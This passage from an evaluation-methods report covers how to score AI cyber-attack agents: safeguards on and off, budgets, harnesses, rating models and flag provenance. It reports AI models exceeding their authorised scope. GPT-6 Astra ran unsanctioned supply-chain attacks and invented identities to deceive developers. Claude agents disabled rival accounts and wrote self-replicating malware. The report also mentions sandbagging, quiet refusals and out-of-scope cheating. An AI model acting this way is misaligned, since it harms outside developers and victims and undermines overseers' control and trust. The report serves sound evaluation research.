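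| What share of successful attacks do the safeguards prevent? | 1 − (on ÷ off) | 90% | 92% |
| How many more attacks would succeed if the safeguards failed? | Off − on | 18 per 100 | 55 per 100 |

A developer that published only the third row could claim a small improvement, but the people under attack would face two and a half times as many successful attacks, assuming attackers try as often as before. To keep the rate at 2%, the newer model's safeguards would have to prevent 58 of the 60 successes, or about 97%. If safeguards keep preventing the same percentage of successes as the model becomes more capable, more attacks succeed.

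The last row matters if somebody steals the model, finds a reliable way past its safeguards, or is approved to use a less restricted version. By that measure, much more depends on the newer model's safeguards than on the older one's.

A hundred runs are enough to show that 60% is higher than 20%, but too few to compare 2% with 5%. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 44% of the time. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 590 runs of each model. It therefore makes sense to use most of the runs for the series with safeguards on, where successes are rare. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that applies this principle by continuing to test where the uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is already precise.

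Refusal rates are easier to collect, but they cannot replace these runs. An attack consists of many requests, and the attacker can rephrase any that the model refuses. A more skilled model's answers may also help the attacker more, so a model that refuses more often than its predecessor could still be more useful to an attacker.

Safeguards can also obstruct defenders. After agents from OpenAI's test broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards got in the way. It used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, instead, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports. Evaluators should therefore also test each model as a defender both with and without its safeguards. If a model keeps 80% of its flags with the safeguards off and 50% with them on, the safeguards weaken its defence, which a test of attackers alone would not show.

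### What changes the capability figure

The success rate with safeguards off, often called the model's capability, is best read as a lower limit on what the model can do. It depends on the conditions of the test, and an agent with more time, a better harness or a second attempt will usually do better.

Budgets have a large effect on test results. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and even the apparent speed of progress. AISI's Zero Energy range, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, shows how much a time limit could matter. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 42.6 hours and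 cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

With a 24-hour limit, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have become failures, and the evaluator would have seen a large gap in capability between two models that both solve the range. With a limit of one hour, the length of a CyberArena match, all three models would probably have looked about equally harmless. An evaluator can check for this by plotting the success rate against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final success rate mostly reflects the limit.

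The number of attempts matters just as much, and it also affects the results with safeguards on. If the attempts in the invented example were independent, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33% with the older model, and 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% with the newer one.

In practice a provider may suspend the account long before the twentieth attempt. This is a good reason to include account suspension in the test if the public product has it.

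Evaluators can also mistake refusals for inability. An open refusal is easy to find in the logs, but an agent may refuse quietly by stopping early, declaring the task impossible or making only a token effort. Suppose that 10 of the older model's 80 failures with safeguards off were quiet refusals of attacks it could have completed. Its real success rate without safeguards would then be 30%, and the safeguards would have prevented 93% of successes instead of 90%. Counting quiet refusals as failures therefore understates the model's capability and slightly understates the effect of its safeguards.

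Evaluators can reduce this problem by sorting failures into refusals, crashes, exhausted budgets and genuine attempts that failed. They can also give the agent a hint, such as the location of the flaw. If it still fails at a step it handled easily in an ordinary programming task, the cause is probably not a lack of ability. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to catch, and AISI has tested ten methods for detecting it.

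### The harness and the human

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* is often a useful source on harnesses because it includes matches between complete agents. It reports that the right combination of model and harness improved results in attack-defence matches by up to 2.6 times. This supports the general point that a model's score depends on its harness, but 2.6 is a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

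The figure comes from 20-minute matches in which the CAI harness, running the model alias1, played four other agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. Each ran on a different model, so the model and the harness changed together. CAI's 751 points were made up of its best scores from all four matches, while each rival's score came only from its match against CAI. The gap within the matches was much smaller. Claude Code and Codex each took 42.6% of the points against CAI, leaving CAI with 57.4%, or about 1.35 times as many.

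The choice of services also favoured CAI. The researchers used two of their ten services, both rated very easy. These were the only two on which alias1 had beaten GPT-5 in an earlier series, when both models used the CAI harness. Of the other eight, GPT-5 had won four and drawn four. The researchers all work at Alias Robotics, so they were testing their own product. A fair test of the harness would run each model in each harness.

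Palisade more than doubled one model's score by improving its harness, and results varied widely among the defending harnesses in Jain and colleagues' competition, even though they all used the same model. A developer could therefore make a new model look safe by testing it in a harness built for an old one.

The paired runs also need to use the same harness, even if this means connecting the protected model to tools that most customers do not have. Testing the unprotected model in a specialised attack harness and the protected one in an ordinary chat product would lead the evaluator to mistake the effect of the different tools for an effect of the safeguards.

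Human help raises the figure further. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out two intrusions in an isolated Windows network, one of nine steps and the other of ten. The agents worked without a plan, with a plan they wrote or with an expert's plan. A second agent, running on the same model, decided whether each step had met its success condition.

Agents completed more steps with the expert's plan, but failures were common in all three conditions. Many failures came from badly formed commands, mishandled passwords and an unstable environment, which better tools might fix. The results are preliminary, and the researchers checked the judge's verdicts by hand only in the runs with an expert's plan, so errors in the other two conditions could distort the comparison. Still, a professional can plausibly get more out of a model than the model achieves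 alone. Matches between autonomous agents do not measure this, and AISI did not measure it on Zero Energy either.

### Counting what nobody asked for

The propensity figure needs a different denominator from the other two, because an agent can only break a rule if it has the chance. The organisers can create that chance by placing a decoy inside the range, such as a reachable server that the rules put off limits. The propensity figure is then the number of runs in which the agent attacks the decoy divided by the number in which it finds the decoy.

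Suppose an older model finds the decoy in 40 of 100 runs and attacks it in 6, while a newer model finds it in 80 of 100 and attacks it in 8. The newer model breaks the rule in a larger share of all runs (8% compared with 6%) but in a smaller share of the runs where it finds the decoy (10% compared with 15%). The organisers need the rate across all runs to know how many incidents to expect, but the rate among runs where the model finds the decoy is better evidence of how it behaves when it faces the choice.

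The evaluator also has to decide which actions count as cheating. AISI counts any action that an agent takes to achieve the task's goal and that is either out of scope or explicitly forbidden. By that definition, every model in AISI's cyber tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. It would be better to report out-of-scope and forbidden actions separately, since ignoring a clear prohibition is more serious than misjudging an unclear boundary.

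A single safety score that combines misuse and propensity can hide an increase in misuse risk. Suppose the older model in the first example also takes 12 of every 100 opportunities for an out-of-scope action and the newer model takes 3. Adding these rates to the success rates with safeguards on gives 14 for the older model and 8 for the newer one. The newer model would look safer even though it is more than twice as useful to a criminal. The sum also mixes attacks per match with violations per opportunity, and the two problems have different remedies. Stricter account checks may stop a criminal but will not restrain an agent the developer itself is running.

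Such a score should also exclude capability. A high success rate with safeguards off is a concern if the safeguards are weak, but it is what a company wants from an agent it uses to test its own network.

### What the propensity tests found

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether the model would carry out unsanctioned attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment, so none of the agent's actions reached a real system. AISI modelled the scenarios on earlier incidents and asked the agent only to complete a cyber evaluation. AISI switched off the classifiers because they would have blocked the behaviour it wanted to measure.

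In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants harmful code in software that the real target uses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

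Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of the gap between Astra and Sol may reflect capability. Capability probably does not explain the whole gap, since AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often overall. An evaluator could separate willingness from skill by counting the runs in which the agent began an attack, whether or not it finished.

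Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so 29.2% could be too high for a closely supervised agent. The test is more realistic for an agent that works overnight with nobody to ask.

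OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, according to OpenAI's system card for Astra.

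These results can all be correct. OpenAI says it changed Astra's training to improve its alignment, and the changes may have worked in the situations OpenAI tested but not in the ones AISI built. A model therefore has no single propensity that one test can measure. Its rate can be 0% in one scenario and 29% in another, so evaluators should publish the rate for each scenario instead of an average.

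Anthropic has also run simulations built to provoke misconduct, and the misconduct rates were 82% for Claude Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are more useful for comparing models, since they don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is probably a real improvement in situations of this kind, but it would be less reassuring if Anthropic had trained the newer model on similar ones.

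Another experiment involved no hacking task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. In one case, three agents worked on incompatible tasks without knowing about one another. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* reports that the agents stopped each other's programs, disabled rival accounts and built self-replicating malware, although some asked for a human to step in.

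Some of this behaviour has an innocent explanation, since an agent that sees its programs stop for no apparent reason may suspect an intruder and sensibly disable an unknown account. Writing self-copying malware is much harder to justify. The experiment shows that conflicting goals can be enough to start an attack, but not how often this would happen in a normal workplace. An attack-defence match could not have revealed this behaviour, because its rules require the agents to attack each other. To measure it, evaluators need some runs in which the agents share a network and have ordinary work to do.

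### Obedience, error and intent

One objection to drawing any conclusions about safety from these contests is that the agents break in because the organisers tell them to. This objection is right for attacks inside the range, where a high capture rate is no evidence of bad intent.

Out-of-scope actions can help measure safety separately from capability because the instructions do not require them. But an agent may take such actions because it misunderstood what it was allowed to do. AISI tested this by rewriting the instructions to put only the listed, local parts of the environment in scope. Astra still occasionally completed supply-chain attacks on simulated internet targets. Unclear wording may explain some of the original attacks, but it cannot easily explain those that occurred after the rewrite.

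The programmer Simon Willison makes a related objection about AISI's real incident, in which agents acted against outside targets. He finds their behaviour "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had left live internet access open and disabled the classifiers. He is right that this set-up made the incident possible, and it would be unfair to treat the result as typical of the public products.

However, the set-up does not fully explain the events. OpenAI notes that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. Of the 19 events the review identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 involved another developer's models. AISI had tested seven models in 122 runs. The events were concentrated in a few models, though the counts are not rates because the models may have had different numbers of runs. If open internet access and disabled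 classifiers were enough to cause such events, a more even spread would be likely.

A harder problem is that a model told by evaluators that it is in an exercise can mistake a real company for part of it, as Mythos 5 appears to have done when it published its malicious package. This error is dangerous, but it differs from knowingly attacking an outsider.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since Astra may have noticed that its environment was artificial. This could raise or lower the rate, because a model has less reason to hold back if it knows the victims are invented, but may behave unusually well if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

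Evaluators can partly separate the causes of violations by varying the instructions in otherwise identical runs. They could tell the agent in half the runs that everything is simulated and in the other half that the network is live, and within each half make the scope explicit in some runs and vague in others. If the violations disappear when the scope is explicit, vague instructions probably caused them. If they occur only when the agent believes it is in an exercise, the likely cause is a mistaken belief about what is real. Violations that continue when the agent has an explicit scope and is told the network is live would be the hardest to excuse, provided that it believes what it is told.

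## Choosing opponents and turning results into ratings

The result of a match depends on the opponent as well as the player. An evaluator can pit a model against a copy of itself, other models, or one opponent that never changes.

### Mirror matches

Each side in a mirror match should win half the time in the long run, however strong the model is, so the win rate is useful only for testing the arena. If one side wins far more than half, something other than skill is probably helping it. In the Hack The Box matches, one side won nine times and the other twice. Two equal teams would produce a split at least that uneven about 6.5% of the time, so it may have been luck, but a cautious evaluator would swap the sides and play again.

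Of the figures that describe the model, the capture rate is the hardest to compare between versions, because a better model may improve as both attacker and defender. If a new version finds more flaws and also closes more of them, its capture rate against itself may not change. Repair times and availability are easier to compare because they depend less on the opponent.

Copies also share blind spots. If a model overlooks flaws in how programs handle uploaded files, neither copy exploits or repairs them, and the match looks like one between two competent defenders.

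*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a coding contest, has a similar limit. One agent adds a feature to a real program and hides a bug in it, and another agent reviews the code without knowing that there is a bug. A task counts only if a fresh session of the agent that wrote it can also find and repair the bug. This keeps out unsolvable tasks, but as Minn and colleagues acknowledge, it also means that no task can have a bug too hard for the agent that wrote it to find.

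### Cross-play and fixed opponents

Matches between models can rank them, but a raw win rate depends on who else takes part. Suppose an agent wins half of its matches against ten equally skilled agents. If ten beginners join and it beats them 90% of the time, its average rises to 70% although it has not improved. CyberArena's scores have the same weakness because they compare each entrant with the rest of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.6 points would fall if several stronger models joined.

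A program's score can depend heavily on its opponent. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a benchmark in which programs defend a simulated network. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. A defender called KEEP averaged about −187 against the standard attacker, −104 against an attacker called Target A and −1,116 against one called Wrecker. A rule-based defender averaged about −275 against Wrecker, though with slightly different settings. KEEP's score against the standard attacker would therefore be a poor guide to how well it would handle a real intruder that behaved more like Wrecker.

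A fixed opponent has this problem too, but it stays the same from year to year. Minn and colleagues used one to check whether newer models write harder tasks. Within one model family, a fixed solver failed 42.9% of the time on the newest version's tasks, compared with 4.0% on an older version's. Much of that progress might have been hidden if the opponents had been improving too.

A fixed opponent eventually becomes too weak. If it loses 99 of 100 matches to a new model, matches against it cannot show how much better the next model is. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes static ranges as offering "diminishing resistance" for much the same reason. The evaluator then needs a stronger opponent, and the old and new opponents should both play the same set of models for a while so that results from before and after the change can be compared.

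A reference also has to stay unchanged. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, a test by the security lab Irregular that sets models against real phones, databases and networks. FrontierCyber ties each evaluation to a dated record of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. A model that runs on its developer's servers makes a poor reference because the developer can update or withdraw it. An open model that the evaluators store themselves is safer, as long as they keep its harness too.

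### From wins to ratings

Cross-play produces a table of wins and losses, and strong agents may have had harder opponents than weak ones. The usual way to correct for this is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each player one rating, and the difference between two ratings determines the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Here a and b are the ratings of A and B. If they are equal, each player has a 50% chance. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, is the same formula with larger numbers:

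P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Multiplying a Bradley–Terry rating by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, converts it to Elo points. A player that beats its opponent 75% of the time has odds of three to one. Its Bradley–Terry lead is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10, which converts to about 191 Elo points.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
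| 191 | 75% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

A program fits the model by searching for the ratings that make the actual results most likely. Ratings also let a league skip some of its matches. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are three to one in each pairing. The model multiplies them to get nine to one, so it predicts that A beats C 90% of the time even if they never meet. This saves a great deal of money when the model is right, but A might do much worse against C than predicted.

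If a player wins every match, raising its rating always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. Evaluators usually add a penalty for extreme ratings to prevent this. The size of that player's lead then depends partly on the penalty.

Draws matter more in hacking contests than in most games. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, 40 to 50% of the matches between alias1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were draws. The researchers take this as a sign that the two models are about equally capable on most machines, but two agents will also draw if neither can capture a flag.

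The original Bradley–Terry model does not allow for draws. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a league of language models in ten games, run for Google DeepMind and Kaggle, that counts a draw as half a win for each side. This choice can change the ratings a lot. Suppose A wins four matches against B, loses one and draws five. If draws count as half-wins, A scores 65% and leads by about 108 points, whereas if the evaluator discards them, A has won 80% of the remaining matches and leads by about 241.

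Each rating applies to a model and its harness together. In SWE-Duel, Claude Opus 4.8 came second of 11 with a rating of +2.46 in a harness called mini-swe-agent, and eighth with −1.41 in Claude Code. According to the formula, the first combination would beat the second in about 98% of matches, although each had played only ten matches.

SWE-Duel also shows that a single rating can hide whether a model is better at attack or defense. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness finished first because it repaired 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed. Opus 4.8 finished second largely because reviewers failed to repair 27.3% of its bugs, the highest rate in the contest. An evaluator who wants to know how well models attack or defend needs a separate rating for each role.

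### CyberArena's rating model

CyberArena estimates three abilities for each entrant: attack, defence and keeping the service available. According to 机器之心, its rating model also accounts for the difficulty of the challenge, the type of flaw, the round, and what happened in the previous round. Besides difficulty, each challenge has a property called discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong entrants from weak ones.

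A simplified version shows how the parts fit together. If the attacker has attack rating a, the defender has defence rating d and the challenge has difficulty h, then

P(capture) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + h − a))

An attacker rated 1 captures the flag 73% of the time when the defender's rating, d, and the challenge's difficulty, h, are both 0. On a harder challenge, with h = 1, its chance falls to 50%. If the defender's rating is also 1, the chance falls to 27%. Fitting the model to many matches gives an estimate of how much of the difference in capture rates comes from the challenge and how much from the defender.

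Playing every pair once on each of the 40 challenges would have been expensive, since the 12 entrants make 66 pairs and would have needed 2,640 matches. CyberArena instead started with 48 randomly chosen calibration matches to get a first estimate of the ratings. It then added matches in batches of 24, each time choosing the ones that should provide the most information.

In a Bradley–Terry model, the information one match provides about the gap between two players is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one of them wins. This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 if the favourite wins 90% of the time and about 0.01 if it wins 99% of the time. An evaluator therefore learns about 25 times as much from an even match as from one the favourite wins 99% of the time.

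After each batch, CyberArena re-estimated all the abilities using the Laplace approximation, which finds the most likely values and describes the uncertainty around them with a bell curve. By the 22nd batch, the scores were barely changing. This gives some reassurance, but not much, because 24 new matches are only about 5% of 466 and could hardly move the scores much even if they were wrong.

If all 22 batches were full, they contained 528 matches, and at least 62 of them were invalid. Excluding invalid matches could bias the ratings if some entrants cause more failures than others.

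Choosing close matches makes the raw win rates harder to interpret, since strong entrants mostly meet other strong entrants. It also makes the ranking depend more on the rating model being right, so the researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model and compared the two rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.85. With 12 entrants, this means the two methods ordered roughly five of the 66 pairs differently.

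One of those pairs is the top two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. CyberArena's own model ranks Sol first, while Bradley–Terry ranks Opus 5 first. The difference between them is not significant (p = 0.41), so it would be unsurprising even if they were equally strong. The two methods may disagree because Bradley–Terry uses only the winner of each match, so a win by 100 points to 33 counts the same as a win by one point. An entrant that wins slightly less often but by larger margins therefore does better in CyberArena's model than under Bradley–Terry.

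The two methods agree on most other pairs, which is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the details of one formula. But both methods use the same matches, so their agreement cannot reveal mistakes in the matches themselves. For example, if an entrant had seen some of the challenges in training, both methods would overrate it.

### How many matches are enough

Claude Opus 5 entered CyberArena only in the 18th batch. Leaving out three draws, it won three of its five matches against Sol, or 60%. The 95% Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when there are few matches, is

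(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6, n = 5 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 23% to 88%. Opus 5 could be anywhere from about 210 Elo points weaker than Sol to 350 points stronger, so the eight matches are compatible with either model being clearly better. The ratings are somewhat more precise because they also use both models' results against other entrants.

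Settling the order of Sol and Opus 5 would take far more matches. If Opus 5 really wins 60% of decided matches, an evaluator would need about 194 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If three in eight matches continued to end in draws, that would mean about 310 matches in total and cost roughly $15,000 in model use. If the true figure were 75%, about 46 matches, including draws, would be enough. Larger differences take fewer matches to detect, so the lead that Sol and Opus 5 have over the rest of the field is much more secure than their order.

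One way to get more information from each match is to use the result of every round, as CyberArena's model does. This gives up to six chances to see a capture instead of a single win or loss. These observations contain more information than the final result, although they are not independent, because a patch from round one also affects round three.

Evaluators can also reduce the effect of luck by giving opponents the same task. Every SWE-Duel opponent faces the same set of bugs from a given author, and Plomecka and colleagues replay games with the players' positions swapped and the same random starting conditions. In a fixed-role match, evaluators could similarly have each model take a turn attacking and defending the same network.

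Another saving comes from stopping once a pair's order is clear. Plomecka and colleagues give every pair in each game a full quota of matches at first. They then take the estimated gap d between two players and its variance V, and calculate

confidence = Φ(|d| / √V)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quota stays the same up to 95% confidence and then shrinks towards zero. In their league this saved about 62% of the matches. A late entrant to SWE-Duel needs even fewer, since it plays only five of the ten existing participants. That is enough for a rough position but not for a precise rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the late entrant, lost four of its five matches and drew one, so about all its results can show is that it belongs near the bottom.

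Extra matches on the same few challenges help less than you would expect from the match count, because a model that happens to know a particular program well will keep winning on it. With 40 challenges, 310 matches between the same two models would use each challenge about eight times.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Giving each player one rating assumes that the players can be ranked in a single order, which may be wrong for hacking matches. Suppose A attacks at once and neglects its own service. B studies the code, finds every variant of the flaw and deploys one complete patch late in the round. C quickly patches the most obvious variant and then attacks. A may beat B by getting in before the patch is ready. B may beat C by using a variant that C missed. C may beat A, because C's patch stops A's first attack and A has left its own service open.

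If each of these three players wins 70% of its matches against one opponent and 30% against the other, they all have the same average win rate. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives them the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair, which is off by 20 percentage points each time. More matches will not reduce this error, because it comes from the Bradley–Terry model and not from chance.

Separate ratings for attack and defence do not solve this by themselves. In the simplified CyberArena formula, A captures B's flag more often than B captures A's if

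a(A) − d(B) > a(B) − d(A), which is the same as a(A) + d(A) > a(B) + d(B)

The player with the larger sum of attack and defence is therefore always the favourite, so these sums cannot produce a cycle. Cycles become possible when a model gives each player separate abilities for different types of flaw, since one player may be good at exploiting the flaws that another defends badly. CyberArena's full model includes such abilities, so it can represent some cycles that Bradley–Terry cannot.

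Researchers who study game-playing programs have known about this problem for years. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) splits the results of a league into a part that a single rating can explain and a cyclic part that it cannot. It also shows that copies of a player can distort the ranking. Suppose somebody enters a second copy of B in the example above. A now has two opponents that it beats 70% of the time and one that usually beats it, so its average win rate rises to about 57%, while C's falls to about 43%. The ratings now put A first and C last, although none of the three players has changed.

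This could easily happen in a league of language models, where developers enter several versions of one model that may share weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which weights each opponent by its share of the best mixed strategy, so that adding a copy of an opponent doesn't change the ratings. Nash averaging is harder to explain than Elo, and its weights can be unstable when there are few matches.

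Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are most common among players of middling strength and become rarer near the top. If this also holds for hacking, cycles are most likely among the nine entrants in the lower part of CyberArena's table, which are only 11 points apart. But the argument comes from games such as Go and StarCraft, so it may not apply to hacking.

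Cycles may not do much harm in practice. Plomecka and colleagues cite recent experiments in which Elo was a reliable baseline for ranking agents. A method based on the voting theory of Condorcet, who described cycles among majorities, did better on real data from Atari games.

CyberArena probably ran too few matches to detect a cycle like the one between A, B and C. Its 466 matches amount to about seven per pair. A player who wins 70% of the time would typically win 5–2, but an equally matched player would also win at least five of seven about 23% of the time. Detecting such a difference reliably would take about 47 decided matches per pair.

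Choosing matches for the information they are expected to provide can make this worse. If A is rated far above C, a match between them looks like a waste of money, so the league may never discover that C wins. It is sensible to reserve some matches in every batch for random pairs and to publish each pair's results next to the ratings, so that readers can see where the predictions fail.

### Can a relative score saturate?

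机器之心 argues that a strong enough model can saturate any static benchmark, while a contest like CyberArena cannot be saturated because the opponents keep changing too. This is partly right, since Elo ratings have no maximum. If a new model beats the current leader three times out of four, it is rated 191 points higher.

But matches can still stop showing which agents are better. Checkers always ends in a draw with perfect play, so a league of perfect players would all get the same rating. Attack-defence matches could also end in draws if every agent can find and patch the flaw before its opponent gets in. CyberArena's 40 challenges do not become harder as the agents improve, and three of its entrants could already solve the same 30 of them without an opponent. The organisers will eventually have to write harder challenges, just as they would for a static test.

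SWE-Duel partly avoids this because the agents write the tasks themselves. But the best reviewer already repairs more than 98% of the bugs, and agents can only write tasks that they can solve themselves.

The more serious limitation is that relative scores don't measure what a model can do in absolute terms. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two ratings, b − a, so adding 500 points to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged. A league could publish the same table as the year before even if every model had become ten times better at breaking into networks. First place also doesn't show that a model can break into a well-defended network. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the winner in CyberArena, failed every run on AISI's hardened range.

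An evaluator can partly fix this by keeping some old models in the league. Plomecka and colleagues set the zero point of their scale at the average rating of fixed baseline models, so a new model's rating shows how far ahead of them it is. This measures progress, but only relative to other models. To show what a model can do, the evaluator also has to report results on tasks that are meaningful outside the league, such as taking control of a particular network within a given time.

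### Training attackers and defenders against each other

When developers use matches for training, the attacker and the defender can in principle both keep improving without anybody writing new challenges.

Most of this work has taken place in simulators. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes CyberBattleSim, in which an attacker moves from machine to machine through a simplified network. Researchers later added a defender so that the two could train together. The survey warns of a "reality gap": an agent that learns to choose from a short list of abstract actions may be of little use on a real network. Copies of real systems on virtual machines are more realistic, but they are slower and more expensive to run than simulators.

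Early results from real machines are modest. A small open model trained as both attacker and defender on four vulnerable machines. The attacker stole login details in 71% of episodes, up from 5% before training, and captured an ordinary user's flag in 21%, up from 2%. These percentages come from a single training run, in which the attacker captured six user flags and one administrator flag. Training clearly changed the attacker's behaviour, but another run might give quite different results.

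The evidence about the defender is weaker. The defender learned to fix some settings and file permissions. The share of its commands that were valid and ran without errors rose from 51% to 76%, but such commands may do nothing to keep an intruder out.

The choice of rewards caused many of the problems. When the attacker received points for valid commands, it repeated harmless network scans to collect them. When it received points for intermediate steps, it sometimes stopped after stealing a password or the user flag. It reached the administrator flag only after the researchers removed these bonuses. The trained attacker earned a lower average reward than the untrained model because it tried difficult attacks that usually failed. The training reward can therefore be a bad measure of whether the training worked.

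The capture rate during training can mislead as well, since both players keep changing. In an invented example, researchers save the attacker and the defender from before and after training and play all four combinations:

| Capture rate | Old defender | New defender |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 20% | 5% |
| New attacker | 60% | 20% |

The capture rate was 20% at both the start and the end of training, but the other two cells show that both players had improved a great deal. The training log alone would not show this improvement.

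Even this table uses only opponents from the same training run, so an attacker may have learned to exploit one defender's habits, and a defender to stop one attacker. Cycles make this worse, because each agent can forget how to beat an earlier opponent while it learns to beat the current one. DeepMind had this problem with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, and addressed it by training against a league that included past versions. A hacking agent would need something similar, and tests against opponents from outside the training run would show whether the method had worked.

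A trained agent can also serve as a fixed opponent for people. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) set human and automated defenders against the same trained attacker in a 40-round game on a six-node network. Some of the people received extra information based on an automated defender's model of the game, but this produced no statistically reliable improvement in overall protection. The researchers recommend reporting each stage of the game separately, because the overall score hid differences in how the defenders behaved. The human defenders were online workers with a software or IT background, so professional defenders might use the information better.

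Contests can also improve a model without training it to attack. *Adversarial Arena* (2026) had teams build attackers and defenders and used the conversations between the two as training data. The researchers report that this significantly improved a model's ability to write secure code. Defenders want that skill, so this is a more attractive use of contests than training a better attacker, although the same conversations could presumably train an attacker as well.

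## Checking how a flag was won

A rating method counts every flag on the scoreboard the same, however the attacker got it. In the match over the invoice site, agent A could have been credited with B's flag without using the planted flaw. It might have found a second flaw the organisers didn't know about, or a backup copy of the flag they had forgotten to delete. If the organisers had taken the challenge and its flag from an old competition, A might have memorised the flag during training. A could also have altered the referee's records, or B's service might have crashed and exposed the flag file.

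Most tests check only the string an agent submits. In the version of Cybench that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes, an agent may submit three answers, and an answer is correct if it contains the flag. The tests in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accept only the exact flag, with no partial credit. Grading this way requires no judgment, but it doesn't show how the agent got the flag.

### How often an attack produced the flag

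In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts at static challenges. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tried 240 challenges from four collections, with a budget of $3 per attempt.

The researchers' software finds the first step in each log that actually attacked the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the attack came first and the flag then came from the target, the win is genuine. If the flag came from the target with no attack before it, the agent probably found it unprotected. When the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, human experts decided whether the model had worked it out, remembered it or guessed it. Two judging models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the steps independently.

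The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Some of the counts below follow from the published shares and totals.

| Where the flag came from | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that the log shows | 770 | 72.9% |
| Reasoning that a human expert confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target, but with no attack in the log | 151 | 14.3% |
| The model's memory | 9 | 0.9% |
| An outside source, such as a published solution | 8 | 0.8% |
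| A leak within the run, a guess or an unclear source | 3 | 0.3% |

If only the first row counts, the models' scores fall by 17.4 to 22.6%. These must be percentage points, because the overall success rate falls from 76% of usable attempts to 55%. This standard is harsh, because a model that decodes a cipher in its reasoning has solved the puzzle even if it never ran a program. If the second row also counts, the success rate is 64%, so about 12 points of the original score lack good evidence.

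The stricter count also changes the ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new scores is 0.60 overall and −0.06 on the Hack The Box challenges, where the two rankings are almost unrelated. With only six models, a few swaps in rank are enough to change the correlation a lot, and all six scores fell by a similar amount.

Some of the 151 flags in the third row may have been won legitimately. On an easy challenge, reading the text inside a program can be the intended solution, and Milner and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can then look like a shortcut. Security researchers agreed with 86.7% of the labels they checked for this row, but they checked at most about 30.

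The count of 17 flags from memory or outside sources, however, understates how much leaked solutions help. If a model remembers a published attack and carries it out, the flag goes in the first row because the log shows a real attack.

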